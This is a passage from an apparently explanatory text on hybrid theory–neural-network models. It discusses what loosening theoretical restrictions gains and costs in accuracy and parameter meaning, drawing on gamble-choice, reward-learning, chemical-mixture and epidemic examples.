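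Plots of the learned parameters and the stores can reveal what the network is doing. In basin 73014, the warning signs were a capacity that followed the water content and a store whose level stayed flat. Values at the edge of their permitted range are also suspect. In the implausible hybrid, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found the drainage times of the first two stores at their lower limits, as training favored moving the water through faster. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, call it risky at best to claim that a model is interpretable because of the constraints its designer prescribed.

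A network-only baseline, with the same inputs and training data, shows how much of the accuracy can be achieved without theory. It is best to also report the theory's score with constant parameters. In basin 94001, the conventional model scored 0.926 with constant parameters and 0.957 with daily ones, while the network alone scored 0.935. The hybrid's entropy was also below the network's. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues take this to mean that the theory describes the basin adequately. The high score with constant parameters is the stronger evidence, because daily adjustments could not have produced it.

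## What flexibility gains and what it costs

In the British river hybrids, adding a theory could make the network less accurate, and the parameters could still lose their meaning. This doesn't fit well with the trade-off modellers often describe, in which looser models predict better and stricter ones have meaningful parameters. One way to measure the trade-off is to relax one restriction at a time and record how both the predictions and the parameters change.

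For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. For example, a problem might offer $40 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their models predicted what share of people would choose each gamble.

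### From expected utility to an unrestricted network

The stricter models compute a value V for each gamble and convert the two values into choice probabilities with the logit formula. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ is

V = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ

where u describes how much people care about each payoff. Economists usually give u a simple formula, but Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn the curve. In prospect theory, people also treat probabilities subjectively, so a second network learns a weighting curve π:

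V = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ)

The next model drops the multiplication and the sum. A single network receives all the payoffs and probabilities of one gamble and returns that gamble's value, but it still has no information about the other gamble. The last model is an unrestricted network that receives both gambles and returns the choice probability directly.

Peterson and colleagues trained the models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often each model wrongly predicted which gamble most people chose. It also includes their mixture of theories, which they designed after seeing how well the other models did.

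| Model | Wrong about the majority | What a researcher can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18.6% | One utility curve |
| Prospect theory | 17.7% | One utility curve and one weighting curve |
| Mixture of theories | 15.9% | Two curves of each kind, and which problems use them |
| Unrestricted network | 15.2% | No separate curves |

Replacing prospect theory's formula with a network that values each gamble separately reduced squared error more than replacing expected utility with prospect theory did. Giving the network both gambles at once reduced it the most.

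How people value a gamble can depend on the alternative. Suppose one problem offers a choice between an even chance of $10 or $12 and an even chance of $20 or $22, and another offers a choice between $11 for certain and an even chance of $42 or nothing. The average payoffs are $11 and $21 in both problems, so a model that compares only averages predicts the same choices. But in the first problem the second gamble dominates, meaning it always pays more, and people can see this without weighing any risks. A model with a learned utility curve can predict different choices in the two problems, but if it values each gamble separately, it cannot take dominance into account.

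Peterson and colleagues then restored the multiplication and the sum but let the curves depend on the problem. Predictions hardly improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs in the other gamble. Adding interactions between the probabilities helped only slightly. Letting both curves depend on everything did not help further, probably because that model had twice as many parameters as the unrestricted network. So most of the missing accuracy was lost because of one assumption, that people value a payoff without regard to the other gamble.

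### What the learned curves measure

The learned utility curve in the expected-utility model looked much like the ones economists had proposed. It flattened as payoffs grew and differed between gains and losses. Given enough data, it predicted better than any of the classic formulas.

A utility curve doesn't measure the same thing in expected utility theory and prospect theory. Suppose that people are indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and that nothing has a utility of zero. Expected utility theory then requires u(40) to be half of u(100), so the curve bends considerably. If people instead give a probability of one half a weight of 0.42, prospect theory requires u(40) to be only 0.42 of u(100), and the curve is almost straight. The weighting curve then accounts for most of the caution that the utility curve represents in expected utility theory. An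 economist who compares utility curves across studies has to know which theory's restrictions each study used.

The curves also need a fixed scale. Doubling u and halving π leaves every value unchanged, so a researcher can say that people overweight small probabilities only after fixing the weight of a guaranteed outcome at 1. Peterson and colleagues found that people overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than in typical applications of prospect theory. They attribute the smaller effect partly to their wider range of problems.

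In the mixture of theories, one utility curve treats gains and losses symmetrically and the other gives losses more weight. One weighting curve is a straight line, and the other overweights low probabilities. Two networks take both gambles as input and set each curve's share in the blend. For example, if a loss of $10 has a utility of −10 on one curve and −20 on the other, a 30 percent share for the second curve gives −13. Each curve keeps a familiar meaning, but no single number measures how much people dislike losses. That depends on the problem, mainly on its largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

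The mixture closed about four-fifths of the accuracy gap between expected utility and the unrestricted network, and it matched the network in squared error. The researchers had to find it themselves. They looked for problems where the simpler theories failed, noticed the dominated gambles and a group of problems that set likely losses against high uncertainty, and guessed that people use different strategies. Such a search is not guaranteed to succeed. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues from computational learning theory that converting a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes intractable.

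Letting a neural network learn the shape of a curve improved accuracy little by comparison. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a computer search for short formulas that fit the same kind of data. The search found a version of prospect theory that correctly predicted 82.4 percent of majority choices, within a tenth of a percentage point of the neural version. The best formula in the search kept curves like those of prospect theory but changed how the two gambles are compared.

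### How the ranking depends on the amount of data

Before this experiment, flexible models had usually done badly at predicting choices between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams trained models on 210 problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th.

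The organisers scored each entry by how many people they would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The entry without theory scored 15. The winner, a machine-learning model that used the predictions of a psychological theory called BEAST as one of its inputs, scored 24. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 23. With so few problems, theory improved the predictions, and adding machine learning to a good theory made little difference.

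Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, attribute the weakness of ordinary machine learning in this field mainly to scarce and noisy data. One remedy is to train a network first on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a theoretical model of human choice, and then on real ones. The network starts from the theory's predictions, but enough real data can override them.

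Peterson and colleagues trained the models on increasingly large parts of their data and found that the ranking changed. On samples the size of earlier experiments, BEAST beat every other model, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, weights payoffs by their rank and cannot favour a gamble that is worse at every level of payoff. It did better than the original version on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. Psychologists may therefore have preferred it partly because their experiments were small.

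The mixture of theories needed less data than the unrestricted network to reach the same accuracy, as models with built-in knowledge often do.

### The same theories in the laboratory

A large data set can still come from an unusual group or setting. The 2021 experiment recruited people online. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether the networks from that experiment could predict choices made in a laboratory. They retrained the unrestricted network on the online data. Its mean squared error was 0.0133 on new online problems, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share of people choosing a gamble. On laboratory problems it was 0.0201, about twice the error of BEAST, which researchers had developed for such data.

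Transfer from laboratory to online data also failed. Another network, trained on choices generated by BEAST and then on laboratory data, had an error of 0.0053 in the laboratory and 0.0277 online. Thomas and colleagues noticed that online choices were closer to 50/50, even when one gamble was clearly better, and suspected that some participants were guessing. When they added guessing and other random noise to the laboratory network, its online error fell to 0.0153.

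The mixture of theories gives dominated gambles a fixed probability of being chosen, but guessing would produce the same pattern. If a fifth of participants guess, a tenth of all participants will choose the worse gamble even if everyone else avoids it. A psychologist might interpret the fixed probability as part of a decision strategy when it partly reflects inattention among people taking part on a website. Testing the model on new problems from the same website can't separate the two, because those data also include inattentive participants.

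### Restrictions on memory in reward learning

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, relaxed a theory of learning in a similar way. In their experiment, 862 people repeatedly chose among four actions whose rewards, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over time. The standard theory gives each action a value Q, an estimate of its reward, and updates it after each choice:

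new Q = Q + α · (reward − Q)

The learning rate α is a theoretical parameter. If the current value Q is 50, the reward is 70 and α is 0.3, the new value is 56. In the best version of this model, unused values also fade, and there is a tendency to repeat or switch actions.

Eckstein and colleagues replaced its formulas with networks and then let the networks use more information. They tested every model on people who were not in the training data.

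| Model | Restriction removed | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | None | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Updates follow a fixed formula | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Updates ignore the values of other actions | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | People remember the past only through current values | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | All remaining restrictions | 68.3% |

Replacing the formula alone made no significant difference, and the learned update was close to the straight-line rule of the standard theory. But this first network kept the theory's most important restriction, which was on what people remember, so the result did not show that the theory was right.

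Suppose α is 0.5 and an action's value starts at 50. Rewards of 40 and then 60 lead to a value of 52.5, whereas 80 and then 60 lead to 62.5. The model is therefore more likely to repeat an action after its rewards have fallen to 60 than after they have risen to 60. People showed the opposite tendency. In simulated choices, the two more flexible hybrids reproduced people's tendency, but the standard model and RL-ANN did not.

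Memory-ANN matched the unrestricted network's predictive accuracy despite several restrictions. It treats all four actions alike, and the values of unchosen actions fade exponentially. One module receives the rewards but not the actions that earned them, another receives the actions but not the rewards, and the model adds their outputs. Removing any of these restrictions did not improve predictions on this task.

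As accuracy improved, the theoretical parameters lost their original meaning. Memory-ANN has no learning rate, and its Q is no longer a running estimate of reward. The model maps each new reward directly to a value, using an internal state that summarises earlier rewards. Eckstein and colleagues interpreted the main dimension of this state as sensitivity to reward after inspecting how it affected the values. This dimension also predicted how quickly people responded, although the model had not been trained on response times. That is useful outside evidence for the new quantity, but it does not recover the learning rate. The standard model's learning rate is still easy to estimate, though it may summarise a process that people don't use.

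The task determines which restrictions a model has to drop. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applied similar models to humans and other primates in tasks where the best option changed during the experiment. Of the variants it compared, a version of Context-ANN made the best predictions.

### Setting the balance with a weight

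Instead of removing restrictions one by one, a modeller can adjust how much a theory contributes. Wang, Mo and Zhao's theory-based residual networks combine two utilities:

V = (1 − δ) · V(theory) + δ · V(network)

The combined model reduces to the theory when δ is 0 and to the network when δ is 1. Wang, Mo and Zhao used this design with a logit model for travel, prospect theory for risk and a theory of how people discount future rewards. The combined models predicted better than the theories alone and modestly better than the networks alone, and their utilities were more regular than the networks'.

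The weight doesn't by itself give the theoretical coefficients a fixed meaning. If both parts receive travel time, the effect of one extra minute is

(1 − δ) · β + δ · (slope of the network)

so the network can offset a wrong β, just as the neural remainder could offset a wrong stiffness for the spring. If δ is 0.2 and β is too high by 0.01, lowering the network's slope by 0.04 cancels the error. If δ is 0.8, lowering it by 0.0025 is enough. A small δ therefore protects β only if training also penalises large network outputs or fixes β beforehand. Otherwise the network can simply grow to make up for its small weight.

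### Penalising distance from a theory

Tang (2026), in *Convex Hybrid Modeling*, starts from a complete theoretical model h° and penalises departures from it. The fitted model h minimises

Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · ‖h − h°‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tang represents the departure as a sum of smooth bumps centred on the data points, instead of a neural network. For a single measurement far from any others, the model corrects a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the theory's error. If the theory is off by 0.10, the correction is about 0.099 when λ is 0.01, 0.05 when λ is 1 and 0.001 when λ is 100.

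The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution, and this penalty makes the best solution unique. Two analysts who use the same data, bumps and λ will get the same model, which is rarely true of neural networks. The model still depends on λ and on the theory they chose.

Tang's first example is the boiling of a mixture of ethanol and toluene. The reference theory predicts the share of ethanol in the vapour, y, from its share in the liquid, x:

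y = αx / (αx + 1 − x)

with α fixed at 2.973. The real mixture has a composition at which liquid and vapour are the same. This formula can't produce one, because it makes y larger than x for every mixture whenever α is above 1. With 50 measurements, the hybrid recovered the true curve only when λ was below about 1. Stronger penalties pulled it back towards the wrong theory.

The modeller can instead penalise the distance from a family of theories and estimate the theoretical parameters at the same time. For the same mixture, Tang used the Margules model, a standard two-parameter formula for the excess energy of mixing. The error was lower than with the fixed reference at every value of λ. With a better theory, the compromise adds less error because the theory needs less correction from the data.

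For families with non-linear parameters, Tang keeps the problem convex by averaging many versions of the theory, each with its own parameter values. The recommended parameter is the weighted average of those values, which can be misleading because it may describe neither the fitted curve nor any of the versions being averaged. For example, if half the weight is on a decay rate of 1 and half on a rate of 9, the average rate is 5. After one unit of time, the mixture predicts that 18 percent of a substance is left, but a single process with a rate of 5 would leave less than 1 percent.

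Tang also uses λ to compare theories. A hybrid built on the Wilson model needed a weaker penalty than the Margules hybrid to fit well, and Tang concludes that the Wilson model is less physical for this mixture. But most of the weight fell in one corner of the range that Tang allowed for Wilson's parameters, so the hybrid may have needed a weaker penalty because of that range rather than the Wilson equation itself.

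How much accuracy to give up also depends on what the model is for. In a simulated chemical reactor, a stronger penalty made the predicted rates of change less accurate, but controllers based on the models steered the reactor along almost the same paths. An engineer who only needs to control the reactor loses little by staying close to the theory.

### A narrow estimate of the wrong recovery rate

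These compromises assume that moving towards the theory makes the parameters more trustworthy. Loman and Baker show that it can do the opposite. They simulated an epidemic in which each healthy person's risk of infection is

0.003 · S^(−0.05) · I^0.5

where S is the number of healthy people and I the number infected. When the number of infected people doubles, the risk rises by only about 41 percent. In the textbook law, risk is proportional to I, so it would double.

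Loman and Baker generated 50 measurements of the number infected, with 20 percent noise, and estimated the recovery rate with four models. One used the true infection law, one used its correct form with unknown parameters, one replaced it with a neural network, and one used the textbook law. All four matched the measurements closely.

The textbook model gave a narrow confidence interval for the recovery rate, but its best estimate differed from the true value. It also predicted a larger outbreak than the one that occurred. Its infection law could not match the true one, so the fit compensated by shifting the free parameters, including the recovery rate. The interval was narrow because it measured only how precisely the data would determine the recovery rate if the textbook law were true.

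With the network, the estimate was consistent with the true rate, and the interval was barely wider than when the form of the law was known. Flexibility therefore removed the bias with almost no loss of precision. The bias it removed was fairly small, and a second simulated data set gave similar results. In the incoherent feedforward loop, a wrong formula caused larger errors, but they were easier to notice. The network corrects only for errors in the infection law. If people recovered at different rates at different stages of the disease, for example, the model would still be wrong.

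### Telling helpful restrictions from harmful ones

There is therefore no fixed trade-off between accuracy and the meaning of the parameters. On the Swissmetro survey, TasteNet-MNL improved accuracy slightly but changed the values of time greatly. In the reward-learning experiment, gaining almost eight points of accuracy meant losing the learning rate altogether. In the epidemic, a more flexible law improved the parameter without visibly improving the fit.

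Restrictions tend to help both goals when they are close to true and the data are few or indirect. A modeller can check this by fitting a strict model and a flexible one to increasing amounts of data. If the strict model is more accurate on small samples and the flexible one only matches it on larger ones, the restriction is probably sound for that purpose. If the flexible model becomes more accurate and keeps improving, as in the gambling experiment, the restriction is reducing accuracy. The modeller may still accept the lower accuracy, but should then describe the parameter as a summary of behaviour under a simplified theory.

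Neither pattern reveals a parameter that is precise but wrong, because the predictions can be equally good. For that, the modeller has to compare the estimates themselves. Suppose a strict model gives a recovery rate of 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0002, and a flexible one gives 0.0050 with a standard error of 0.0003. If the restriction is true and the strict estimate is as precise as possible, the difference between the two should have a standard error of

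√(0.0003² − 0.0002²) ≈ 0.00022

The observed difference of 0.0008 is more than three times as large, which is strong evidence against the restriction. Econometricians call this a Hausman test. The test requires a flexible model that still identifies the parameter and has a reliable standard error, which is hard to get from a neural network. When flexibility makes the interval very wide, as it did for the egg-laying rate in the insect model, the test has little power and even a badly wrong formula could pass.
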